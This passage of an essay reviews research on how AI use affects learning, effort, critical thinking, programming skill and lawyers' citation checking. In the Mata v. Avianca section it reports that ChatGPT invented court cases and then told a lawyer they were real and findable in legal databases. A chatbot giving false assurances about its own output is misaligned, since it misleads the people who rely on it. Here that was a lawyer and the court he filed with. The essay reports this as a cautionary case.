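| Measure of learning | Test from an outside company | Instructors' own grades |

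The Maryland chatbot had a tutoring mode that guided students toward an answer, but only two instructors were using it at the end of the term. About 74% of students' requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1% were for feedback on their own work. So the trial hardly tested a tutor like the one in Sierra Leone.

The Sierra Leone trial has its own limits as a test of AI, because its Gemini classes also got devices, worked in pairs and followed a new lesson plan, any of which might have helped without a chatbot. Google and Fab AI credit the teachers with an essential part of the gains. Teachers were also closely involved in a larger trial, where they designed the AI tools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that these tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations, measured mostly on supervised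 pen-and-paper exams, where students couldn't have used AI to answer.

Withholding answers is not always necessary and can even be a disadvantage. In *AI tutoring enhances student learning without crowding out reading effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke studied 334 university students preparing for an exam with a reward for good results. Students who could use an AI tutor from the start scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read on their own. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates learn a new topic with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test, and the advantage was still there a week later.

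These students were learning something new, so the chatbot's explanations could teach them what they needed to know. In Turkey, the teacher had already explained the topic, and the students still lacked practice solving problems. A chatbot's answer adds little to that practice and can replace it. The reward in the experiment by Fischer and colleagues may also have encouraged students to use the tutor to learn, as the incentives view would predict, but everyone had the same reward, so we can't tell from the experiment how much it mattered.

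Even when an AI tutor is well designed, students have easier options. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, notes that typically only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. In a study of 6,000 Arizona middle schoolers, half used an AI mathematics tutor for at least two problems a week, and they did better on the state's year-end test than similar students who used it less. The students who used it more may have been more motivated, since nobody assigned the amount of practice at random. *One Click Away* (2026) describes a two-year trial of Khan Academy's AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with the tutor set to coach students and not give them answers. Students seldom used it, and their gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it.

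The Turkish result may apply less to unsupervised work. GPT Tutor kept students from getting easy answers partly because a teacher and another staff member were in the room to stop them from opening anything else. A student who gets a hint at home can paste the same problem into another chatbot and have the solution seconds later.

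## Everyday and programming tasks: when people choose to use AI

People's use of AI only loosely tracks how much time it saves them. A student who pastes a homework problem into a chatbot usually saves time, and people do use AI more on harder tasks. But many also ask a chatbot for things they could do faster alone, and people in general greatly overestimate how much time AI saves.

### Asking a chatbot to add 27 and 56

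Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied this with 24 short tasks in four categories: finding information, working with information, following a procedure and writing. Each category had three kinds of task, each with an easy and a harder version. For example, people had to name one Olympic medalist or five, add two numbers or seven, or review a water bottle in one sentence or five. Even the harder versions take less than five minutes without help.

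In the first study, 498 American adults each did four tasks and could use or ignore a chatbot below the answer box. They used it on 57% of the harder tasks and 38% of the easy ones, or 47% overall. About a fifth never used it, and slightly fewer used it on all four tasks.

People in a separate sample only read the tasks and said whether they would rather do each one alone or with AI. They chose AI for 46% of the harder tasks and 20% of the easy ones, or 33% overall. Almost none of them wanted AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but 21% of the people who actually did that task used it. Of those who had to find another word for "enjoy", 54% used it.

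Yu and colleagues conclude that people underestimate how much they use AI, but their comparison doesn't quite show this because nobody predicted their own behavior. People in the second sample stated a preference, with no chatbot in front of them. Someone may prefer to think of a synonym alone, then fail and ask the chatbot. The researchers also counted even a single message to the chatbot as AI use, including when the person only wanted to confirm an answer or see what it would write.

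Still, the difference was largest on tasks that hardly anyone thought they needed help with. This suggests that just having a chatbot on the page makes people use it more. One participant in a later study explained, "I used AI because it was there."

### Fifty-six seconds expected, seven saved

To measure what AI actually saves, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned 1,001 people to do four tasks either alone or with a chatbot. A separate sample had already estimated how long each task would take with and without it, and how much effort it would need on a scale from 1 to 7.

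| | Expected | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved by AI | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Effort alone | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI | 1.76 | 1.74 |
| Effort saved by AI | 0.90 | 0.62 |

People knew roughly how long they would need alone but expected AI to be twice as fast as it was. They seem to have overlooked the time it takes to enter a prompt. On average, people spent 49 seconds on the prompt and 38 seconds on the answer, and even those who copied the task straight into the chat needed 66 seconds in total.

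AI saved people an average of 7.5 seconds, which was not statistically significant. On the easy tasks, people took 70 seconds with AI and 60 without it. If people did equal numbers of easy and harder tasks, AI must have saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. It saved almost a minute and a half on the five-sentence product review but added 35 seconds when people had to name the color that white and black make.

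People used AI more on tasks where it saved more time. But they also used it on easy tasks, which they would rarely have done if they had only wanted to save time and had judged the savings correctly.

Saving time wasn't their only aim, though. According to the paper's abstract, much of this AI use saved no meaningful time or effort, but in the randomized comparison AI did reduce effort, by about two-thirds as much as people expected. The reduction was significant on 17 of the 24 tasks, and therefore on at least five of the twelve easy ones. Someone who spends ten extra seconds to avoid thinking may be getting what they want, and at the $12 an hour assumed in the first section, those seconds cost about three cents.

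In the first study, people who chose to use AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone. This is weaker evidence because people probably opened the chat when they already found a task difficult.

Two features of the experiment also make AI look less useful than it may be. Everyone in the AI group had to send at least one message per task, even people who knew the answer immediately and would normally have typed it without AI. The researchers excluded wrong and careless answers from the time comparison. These made up 4.7% of the answers people gave alone and 2.3% of those they gave with AI, so AI may have prevented a few mistakes that the comparison doesn't count.

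### What a mistaken belief does to each view

Experience with a tool should correct such beliefs. In Yu and colleagues' third study, 592 people started by doing two tasks with AI, doing two tasks alone, or filling in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with the chatbot available.

People who had just used AI chose it again on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. The questionnaire group used it about as often as those who had worked alone, so starting with AI increased later use, while starting without it made no clear difference. People who had used AI were also less convinced they would be faster without it.

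This differs from the carry-over effect in the fraction experiments because the chatbot was still available. It may be little more than inertia, as one participant kept using the chatbot because they were "already using" it. The study ended within minutes, but that much practice clearly didn't teach people when to stop using the chatbot.

The incentives view can explain these results if people respond to the rewards they *believe* they will get. Anyone who expects the chatbot to save 56 seconds has a good reason to ask it, and should ask less once they learn that it saves seven. If so, people who overestimate the savings would need accurate information more than a larger reward. A bonus for finishing quickly could backfire by pushing them toward the chatbot even on tasks where it slows them down.

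Supporters of the amplification view can point out that the mistaken belief is about AI in particular. When Yu and colleagues asked people to imagine help from another, highly intelligent participant, those people expected to save only 11 seconds. The belief also became stronger after people used the tool. If using a chatbot makes it seem faster than it is, and people use it more as a result, the tool increases their reliance on it even though the benefit of using it has not changed.

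An experiment could help separate these explanations by showing half of the participants their own times with and without AI, then checking whether those participants still use it on easy tasks. If they stopped, the mistaken belief was the main cause. If they continued, they probably wanted to avoid effort or were acting out of habit. Yu and colleagues didn't test this or vary the rewards.

There was also little sign that the chatbot mainly attracted people who dislike thinking. People with a lower need for cognition expected AI to save more time, but they didn't use it significantly more often. A positive attitude toward AI better predicted how often people used it.

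### Workers who trust AI and workers who trust themselves

These tasks were trivial, and nobody's job depended on them. Surveys cover more important work, but they rely on people's own descriptions of how they think.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three tasks they had used it for, yielding 936 usable examples. For each example, people reported whether they had thought critically, how confident they were that they could do the task alone, and how confident they were that the AI could do it.

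They reported critical thinking in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. They also felt that thinking critically generally took less effort with AI than without it.

Workers may trust the AI most on tasks it does well, where checking is least useful according to the rule from the first section. The finding therefore doesn't show that trust in AI makes people careless. Self-confidence fits the rule too, because someone who knows a subject can check an answer faster and is more likely to spot an error. Showing that people checked too little would require knowing how often the AI was wrong on these tasks, which is hard to establish from a survey.

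The 59% is also hard to judge without a comparison. All the participants used AI regularly, and the survey didn't record how often they had thought critically about similar tasks before. People counted different things as critical thinking. For example, a teacher who asked for a picture about hand washing noticed that it had no soap dispensers and asked again, while 114 of the 319 participants described comparing the AI's claims with outside sources.

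The reasons people gave are more useful for comparing the two views. They said they thought critically to improve their work, avoid bad outcomes and develop their skills. They gave lack of time as one reason for not doing so, and tended to simply rely on the AI for routine or low-stakes tasks. The incentives view predicts this, although people may describe their choices as more deliberate than they were.

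### One student, two other explanations

Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, is often cited as evidence that AI weakens critical thinking. According to SBS Swiss Business School's *2024 Study on AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed and interviewed 666 people of various ages and educational backgrounds. *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (Dolan, 2025) reports that heavier users of AI tools showed weaker critical thinking, especially if they were young.

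The result about age suggests one way this correlation could arise without AI doing any harm. If younger people use AI more and also have less education and work experience, AI use will go together with weaker critical thinking even if AI has no effect on it. Gerlich attributes the correlation to AI users offloading more of their thinking and therefore getting worse at it. A survey taken at one time can show that AI use, offloading and weaker critical thinking go together, but not which came first.

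Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, found a similar pattern among 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students rated how far they agreed with statements about their trust in AI, how much they used it and how they approached their coursework. Those who trusted AI more used it more. A student whose use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the wish to understand why things work.

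One of the two main problems with this kind of evidence is reverse causation. Suppose a student finds statistics dull and only wants to pass, so she pastes the exercises into a chatbot. In the survey, she truthfully reports heavy AI use and little wish to understand the material. But her boredom caused her AI use, and she would be no more curious without the chatbot.

Now suppose she fills in the survey the day after failing a test, feeling guilty about her study habits. She agrees strongly that she relies on AI and disagrees that she reflects on what she learns. A classmate with identical habits, who passed the test, reports less reliance and more reflection. In their answers, heavier AI use goes with less reflection, even though the two students behave the same way. This is shared-method bias, which can arise whenever both measurements come from the same person answering the same questionnaire.

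Choudhuri and colleagues tested for this bias by checking whether a single underlying factor could explain most of the variation in students' answers. It explained about 27%, well below the usual limit of 50%. Mood or answering style is therefore unlikely to fully explain the correlations, but a weaker bias could still exaggerate them. The researchers acknowledge that they report associations, not causation, although their title refers to AI's "impacts".

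Their most surprising result concerns students who enjoyed technology, felt comfortable taking risks with it and were confident with computers. These students used AI more and, through that use, scored lower on all three measures. The researchers describe them as particularly prone to disengaging. However, the analysis shows only that they used AI more. It doesn't show that the same amount of use affected them more than it affected other students, which is the second meaning of "amplify" from the first section.

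These indirect effects were also small, and some of the reported figures are inconsistent. An indirect effect in such a model should equal the product of its two steps. One standard deviation more risk tolerance went with 0.29 more AI use, and each unit of AI use went with a 0.21 lower wish to understand. Multiplying these gives a drop of about 0.06, but the paper reports 0.11.

Reverse causation is possible even when researchers measure behavior instead of asking people about it. In the logic-puzzle study *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people who had chosen to ask AI for help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't asked. The people who asked for help may have done so because they were slower to begin with. The researchers therefore estimated each person's initial ability separately before looking for a change in skill.

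All three surveys are consistent with AI making people think less, but also with people using AI most when they already want to think less or when a task needs little thought. Experiments that randomly assign who uses AI can rule out some of these alternative explanations, and several of the more recent ones involve programmers.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made Python code for running several operations at once. None had used it before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with it. All could use written instructions and search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant that could write both programs in full.

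Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The developers who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower. That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives the gap as 17%. The difference was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

The researchers suspect the group without AI learned from its mistakes. The median participant without AI ran into three errors while programming, compared with one in the AI group, and more of the errors in the group without AI involved concepts the quiz tested. Participants with AI were also more likely to regret how they had worked. Some said they had felt lazy or wished they had paid more attention.

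In return, the AI group finished only slightly sooner on average, and the difference was not statistically significant, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The group without AI had more trouble finishing, as four of its 26 members ran out of time on the second program.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns:

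| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
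| Had it repeatedly find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People in the first three groups averaged 69%, and those in the other three averaged 33%. The average across all six groups, weighted by group size, is about 51%, which puts the average without AI at about 66%. The developers who asked for explanations or fixed their own errors therefore seem to have learned about as much as those without AI.

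But people chose how to use the AI, as in the fraction experiments, so this doesn't prove that asking for explanations protects them. The groups are also tiny, and the highest figure, 86%, comes from two people.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point about self-selection and contrasts this study with one by Contractor and Reyes, in which students who learned a topic with AI did better on an unaided test. There too, the benefit went mainly to students who asked for explanations. Those who had the AI write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. The two studies found different average effects of AI, but the same kind of user did best in both. However, the students in Contractor and Reyes's study also chose how to use the AI.

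The developers had little reason to learn the library well. They received a flat $150 and were told to work as fast as they could, and they didn't need Trio for their jobs, as Shen and Tamkin acknowledge. Like the fraction experiments, the study therefore supports the amplification view only for tasks where little is at stake.

The pilot studies show that it is hard to keep people from using AI when it is easy to reach. In the first, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway. The researchers then gave stricter warnings, but about 25% still used it, some during the quiz. They solved the problem by moving to another recruitment platform, where they could record participants' screens. Recording made cheating easier to catch, which would discourage it on the incentives view. But the new participants may also have been more honest, so we can't tell how much the recording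 helped.

### Finding errors in code people produced themselves

Shen and Tamkin tested what developers learned about a library. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) later tested how well people understood programs they had just produced. The 35 participants were students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, and only read the description of a third. The experimenter then planted errors in all three programs and asked the participants to find them. Because each participant did all three tasks, differences in ability between people affect the results less than in the earlier experiment.

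| | Code they wrote alone | Code they produced with AI | Code they had never seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found errors that people credited to memory | 59% | 34% | – |

People understood code they had produced with AI less well than code they had written themselves, but much better than a stranger's code. They evidently learned something from prompting the chatbot, judging its answers and fitting its code into the program.

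Oertel and colleagues estimate that people needed 22% less time per error in their own code than in AI-assisted code, after accounting for experience, skill and the particular task, but the data are compatible with anything from 1% to 38%. The experimenter also planted the errors by hand, so they may have differed unintentionally in difficulty.

Memory may explain part of the result. People can find an error by remembering what they typed, even if they wouldn't understand the program any better a month later. Similarly, ChatGPT users in the MIT essay study had trouble quoting their own essays.

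People took about 14 and a half minutes to produce a program with AI and almost 25 without it. When they used AI, they then spent half a minute longer looking for errors, so they saved about 9 minutes and 40 seconds overall. But they missed more of the four errors planted in each program, leaving an average of about 0.34 more in the AI-assisted programs than in the others.

Dividing the time saved by the extra errors gives a rough break-even point of 28 minutes (9.7 ÷ 0.34). Using AI was faster overall than writing the program by hand only if a missed error takes less time than that to deal with later. In Lijo's office example from the first section, a missed error took up ten hours. This assumes that real errors would be as common as the planted ones, which is unlikely for short programs that had already passed their tests, so the true break-even point is probably higher.

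People didn't use the time they saved to check more carefully. The researchers found no clear difference in how much participants tested the two kinds of program. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially, and one called it "a problem for my future self". Many also said they relied on AI more when a mistake would matter little or be easy to spot, and seven avoided it when they wanted to learn something. Like Lee's workers, these participants described themselves much as the incentives view would.

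In both experiments, people who programmed with AI understood less afterward, and the loss seemed greatest among those who left most of the work to it. Oertel and colleagues found that people were slower to find errors when more of their code came straight from the chatbot or when they had copied more of the task description into it. But the experiments had only 52 and 35 participants, so their estimates of the loss are rough. Oertel and colleagues also cite two other small studies with less clear results. In one, with 15 people, an AI assistant improved performance but not understanding of the existing code. The other, with 21, found no major difference in understanding.

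The effect on speed also differed. AI nearly halved programming time in the later experiment but saved little in Shen and Tamkin's. One possible reason is that Shen and Tamkin's developers were learning an unfamiliar library and many stopped to ask about it, while participants in the later experiment already knew the language they were using.

Both experiments used a chatbot, but many programmers now use agents that write and change whole programs with little supervision. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and others in which 54 students built a website with either an agent or a chatbot. Those with the agent scored much lower on questions about their own code. This is a useful test of the amplification view because both groups had AI and differed mainly in how much of the work their tool made it easy to hand over.

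What people expect to need later may also matter. Oertel and colleagues hid the error-finding task so that participants wouldn't study their code unusually closely. They also cite experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues, in which people who offloaded information did worse on a surprise memory test. When people knew about the test in advance but had to offload anyway, the disadvantage almost disappeared. Programmers who know they will have to maintain the AI's code might likewise try harder to understand it, but none of these experiments tested that.

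## Court filings with invented citations: professionals facing penalties

The programmers in these experiments lost nothing when they missed an error. Lawyers who miss one can lose money, a client's case or their license, and they are trained to look up every case they cite. Even so, courts have caught hundreds of lawyers citing cases invented by chatbots since 2023. Strong incentives are therefore not always enough to make people check a chatbot's output, though it is much harder to find out how many lawyers check properly.

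### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty that covers international flights. His lawyers wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit for suing. Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) describes what they did next in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*.

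Steven Schwartz, a lawyer with about 30 years' experience, did the research. His firm's legal database gave him little access to federal cases, so he tried ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". Like the people who searched only for the dangers of caffeine, he asked for one side, telling ChatGPT to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. It gave a general answer in his favor without citing any cases. When he then typed requests such as "show me more cases", it made some up.

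Schwartz had seen only excerpts of these decisions. He wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca read it for style but didn't look up any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, whom he had worked with for more than 25 years.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases. Schwartz and LoDuca didn't withdraw the filing. When Castel ordered them to produce copies, they submitted more text from ChatGPT. In one decision, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", a claim over a man's death becomes a claim by a passenger who lost his seat on an overbooked flight.

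Schwartz had searched for the full Varghese decision but could not find it. He testified that he thought it might be unpublished or hard to access, and "just never thought it could be made up". He also asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was a real case and whether the others were fake. It replied that they were real and that he could find them in the main legal databases. In his first affidavit, Schwartz suggested that these answers had misled him before he submitted the cases. In a later one, he said he had asked only after Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that Varghese was fake. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

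In June 2023, Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a single $5,000 penalty. They also had to write to Mata and to every judge credited with writing one of the fake decisions. Castel said the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April, so he was punishing the cover-up at least as much as the failure to check the citations.

At the hearing, according to Inner City Press (2023), Schwartz agreed that he had handled about 1,000 cases and said he didn't cite cases without reading them. If that is true, he faced the same rules and penalties as before and only the tool was new, which fits the amplification view. But the only evidence is his own testimony, and Castel didn't believe all of it. LoDuca took a much older shortcut, trusting a colleague, which needed no AI.

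### More than two thousand decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the HEC Paris business school, keeps a public list of similar cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually fake citations, and a few in which AI use remained unconfirmed. The list can't include fake citations that nobody noticed.

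The list had 1,455 cases on May 17, 2026. By November 23 it had 2,334, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. But the number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had brought 117 so far, a pace of about 200 for the full quarter. Some recent decisions had probably not reached the list yet, so the true decline may be smaller.

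Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, gives a breakdown of the American cases, which rose from 11 in 2023 and 37 in 2024 to several hundred a year:

| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to July 27 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 524 | 668 |
| By people representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| By lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| With a monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
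| With a referral to a disciplinary body | 59 | 21 |

People representing themselves account for about 60% of the cases on the list and lawyers for just under 40%. Lawyers probably write most of the filings that cite cases, so a lawyer's filing seems much less likely to end up there. The incentives view predicts this, because people representing themselves have no law license to lose. But they also lack legal training and access to paid databases, and many don't know that chatbots invent cases.

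Charlotin credits the recent decline mainly to better AI models and tools. If he is right, the decline is not evidence that penalties made lawyers more careful. Older models improved less steadily than his explanation suggests. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and looked up more than 8,000 of the citations. The share that were invented, or that paired one case's name with another's reference, fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They didn't test the models lawyers were using by the fall of 2026.

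Some recent penalties are much larger than the one in Mata:

- In June 2026, an Ontario lawyer had to pay the province's legal regulator 31,150 Canadian dollars in costs. An expert called this the highest such sum in Canada, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026).
- In October, a federal judge in New York ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false citations. The judge had already ended the case because of them, as Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports.
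- In November, a federal judge in Delaware imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers. She or he spared a third, who had received the filing at the last minute but accepted responsibility for it, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

The Delaware amount is more typical. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries that involved lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204, though these figures include opponents' legal fees as well as fines.

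Some judges have concluded that smaller sanctions don't deter lawyers. The rise in cases is weak evidence for this conclusion, because careless filings can increase even as each lawyer becomes more careful, if many more lawyers use AI. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

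American courts imposed a monetary sanction in 19% of the 2025 cases and 9% of the 2026 cases, though some of the later cases may still end in one. Langham sees an "ongoing crackdown" in the American figures, but a lawyer reading the list in July 2026 had little reason to think that monetary sanctions were becoming more likely.

### What a check is worth to a lawyer

The checking rule from the first section compares the cost of a check with the loss it is likely to prevent. A false citation costs a lawyer money only if an opponent or the judge notices it, so the rule needs one more term, *s*, for the chance that someone does:

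(1 − q) × d × s × L > c

Suppose a citation has a 2% chance of being false and looking it up always reveals whether it is. Suppose also that someone is certain to notice a false citation in a filing, and that the penalty is $5,000, as in Mata. Checking the citation is then worth 0.02 × $5,000, or $100. A lawyer who values her time at $300 an hour, or $5 a minute, should be willing to spend up to 20 minutes on the check.

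If detection is less likely, the check is worth less:

| Chance that someone notices | Value of a check | Time worth spending |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | 20 minutes |
| 25% | $25 | 5 minutes |
| 5% | $5 | 1 minute |
| 1% | $1 | 12 seconds |

If checking whether a case exists takes a minute, it is worth doing when the chance of detection is above 5%. At a 1% chance, the penalty would have to exceed $25,000 to justify that minute. Spending half an hour reading the case wouldn't be worthwhile even if detection were certain, if its only benefit were to expose a fake, but reading also shows whether the case supports the argument.

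The 2% is an assumption. If detection were certain, a check would be worth about 12 minutes at the lowest rate that Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found for GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, and about 66 minutes at the highest.

A heavy penalty can therefore be a weak incentive. Lawyers who file fake citations might be acting as the incentives view predicts, because they expect nobody to check. But this makes the view hard to test with court records, since a low enough chance of detection could explain any amount of carelessness.

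A very low chance of being caught is implausible when the other side contests a filing. Opposing lawyers have good reason to look up the cases cited against them, as Avianca's lawyers did within two weeks. The $5,000 penalty also does not include damage to a lawyer's reputation or the risk of suspension. On any reasonable estimate of these risks, a one-minute look-up was worthwhile, so most of the lawyers on Charlotin's list probably misjudged something or acted in haste.

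If Schwartz's explanation is true, he misjudged *q*. Someone who is certain that a chatbot can't invent a case sees no chance of an error, so no penalty, however large, gives them a reason to check. This excuse has become much weaker since 2023. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that the publicity around Mata would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Hundreds made it anyway, much as people in the film experiments kept copying wrong answers when they had money at stake. Lawyers have also told courts that they lacked the time to check. A deadline raises *c*, because an hour on the evening before a filing is due may be worth far more than $300.

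### Citing without reading before AI

People cited works they hadn't read long before chatbots. In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury estimated how often scientists do this by studying misprints in citations. Of the 4,300 citations to one famous physics paper, 196 contained a misprint, but only 45 of these misprints were different. The most common one, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times.

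If a four-digit page number can be misprinted in about 10,000 ways, the chance of repeating someone else's misprint by accident is about 1 in 10,000. So at least 151 of the 196 citers (196 − 45) must have copied the reference from another paper. If the other 45 all consulted the original, they make up 23% of the group.

Some of those 45 may also have copied the reference and added a new misprint of their own. To allow for this, Simkin and Roychowdhury modeled each new citer as someone who either consults the original, with probability *R*, or copies the reference from a paper that already cites it. Either way, the citer may introduce a new misprint. With *N* citations, *T* misprints and *D* different ones, this gives:

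R = (D ÷ T) × (N − T) ÷ (N − D) = (45 ÷ 196) × (4,104 ÷ 4,255) ≈ 22%

A further correction, for the time that misprints need to spread, lowers the figure to 17%. They settled on about 20%.

The weak point is the inference that a scientist who copied a reference hadn't read the paper. The scientist may have read it carefully and later copied its details from the nearest reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that, before the internet, copying from a list took about as much effort as copying from the original, and that anyone who used a misprinted reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the error. This is reasonable, but it doesn't cover someone who read the paper years earlier and no longer had it at hand.

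People who make or repeat misprints may be less careful than most. In *Theory of citing* (2011), Simkin and Roychowdhury accept that misprinted citations are not a representative sample and try to correct for this. Using twelve well-known papers, they estimate that authors copied 70–90% of scientific citations. But only famous papers have enough misprints to study, and people may cite a famous result they learned from a textbook.

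Estimates vary with the method used. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* discusses an earlier study by Broadus, in which only 23% of citing papers repeated an error from a well-known book. That study would have missed anyone who copied the reference from a source without the error, so the exact share of unread citations is uncertain. But the misprint that appeared 78 times leaves little doubt that copying was common.

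Lawyers made citation errors before AI too. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026), Benjamin Sobel, Brandon Liu and Sunoo Park examined millions of legal filings from 2015 to 2025. They found that roughly 6% of citations were defective throughout that period and detected no spike after chatbots arrived. This counts against the idea that AI has made legal citations much less reliable overall. There could still be thousands of invented cases, because they would be hard to detect among the human errors. For example, if lawyers drafted a tenth of all filings with AI and left 2% of the citations in them false, the overall error rate would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points.

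Sobel and colleagues distinguish between a citation that refers to no real authority and one that misdescribes a real authority. People who copied references without reading them risked mainly the second kind. A patient reader can still find the physics paper despite a wrong page number, and somebody had usually read it at some point, but the Varghese decision cannot be found because it does not exist.

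The chatbot also made a shortcut available where there was none before. Lawyers could already copy citations from someone else's brief, but they first had to find one that made the same argument. Schwartz could get cases from the chatbot even after he had failed to find support for his argument in a legal database.

A lawyer can pick up an invented case without ever opening a chatbot. In November 2026, the Guardian reported that a senior prosecutor in England had cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search, according to an extract in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

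### The filings that nobody counts

The main limit of the court records is that nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked its citations properly. Bryan Garner, who writes about legal language for the ABA Journal, notes that no bar survey tracks how carefully lawyers check. If American lawyers used AI for 100,000 filings in the first seven months of 2026, the 256 cases on Charlotin's list would be about one in 400, or about one in 4,000 if lawyers used it for a million. Charlotin doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered".

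A low rate would suggest that penalties and training keep most lawyers careful, if courts catch most of the fakes. The list shows that strong incentives don't stop every lawyer from filing invented citations, but not whether lawyers who use chatbots check less than they used to.

Software could supply some of the missing figures. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which an AI agent caught every nonexistent citation and 97% of those that paired a case's name with the wrong reference. Courts could run such a program on every filing but announce it only in some courts, chosen at random. Lawyers in both groups would have the same chatbots and face the same penalties. If those who knew about the program filed far fewer invented cases, then the low chance of getting caught was a large part of the problem.
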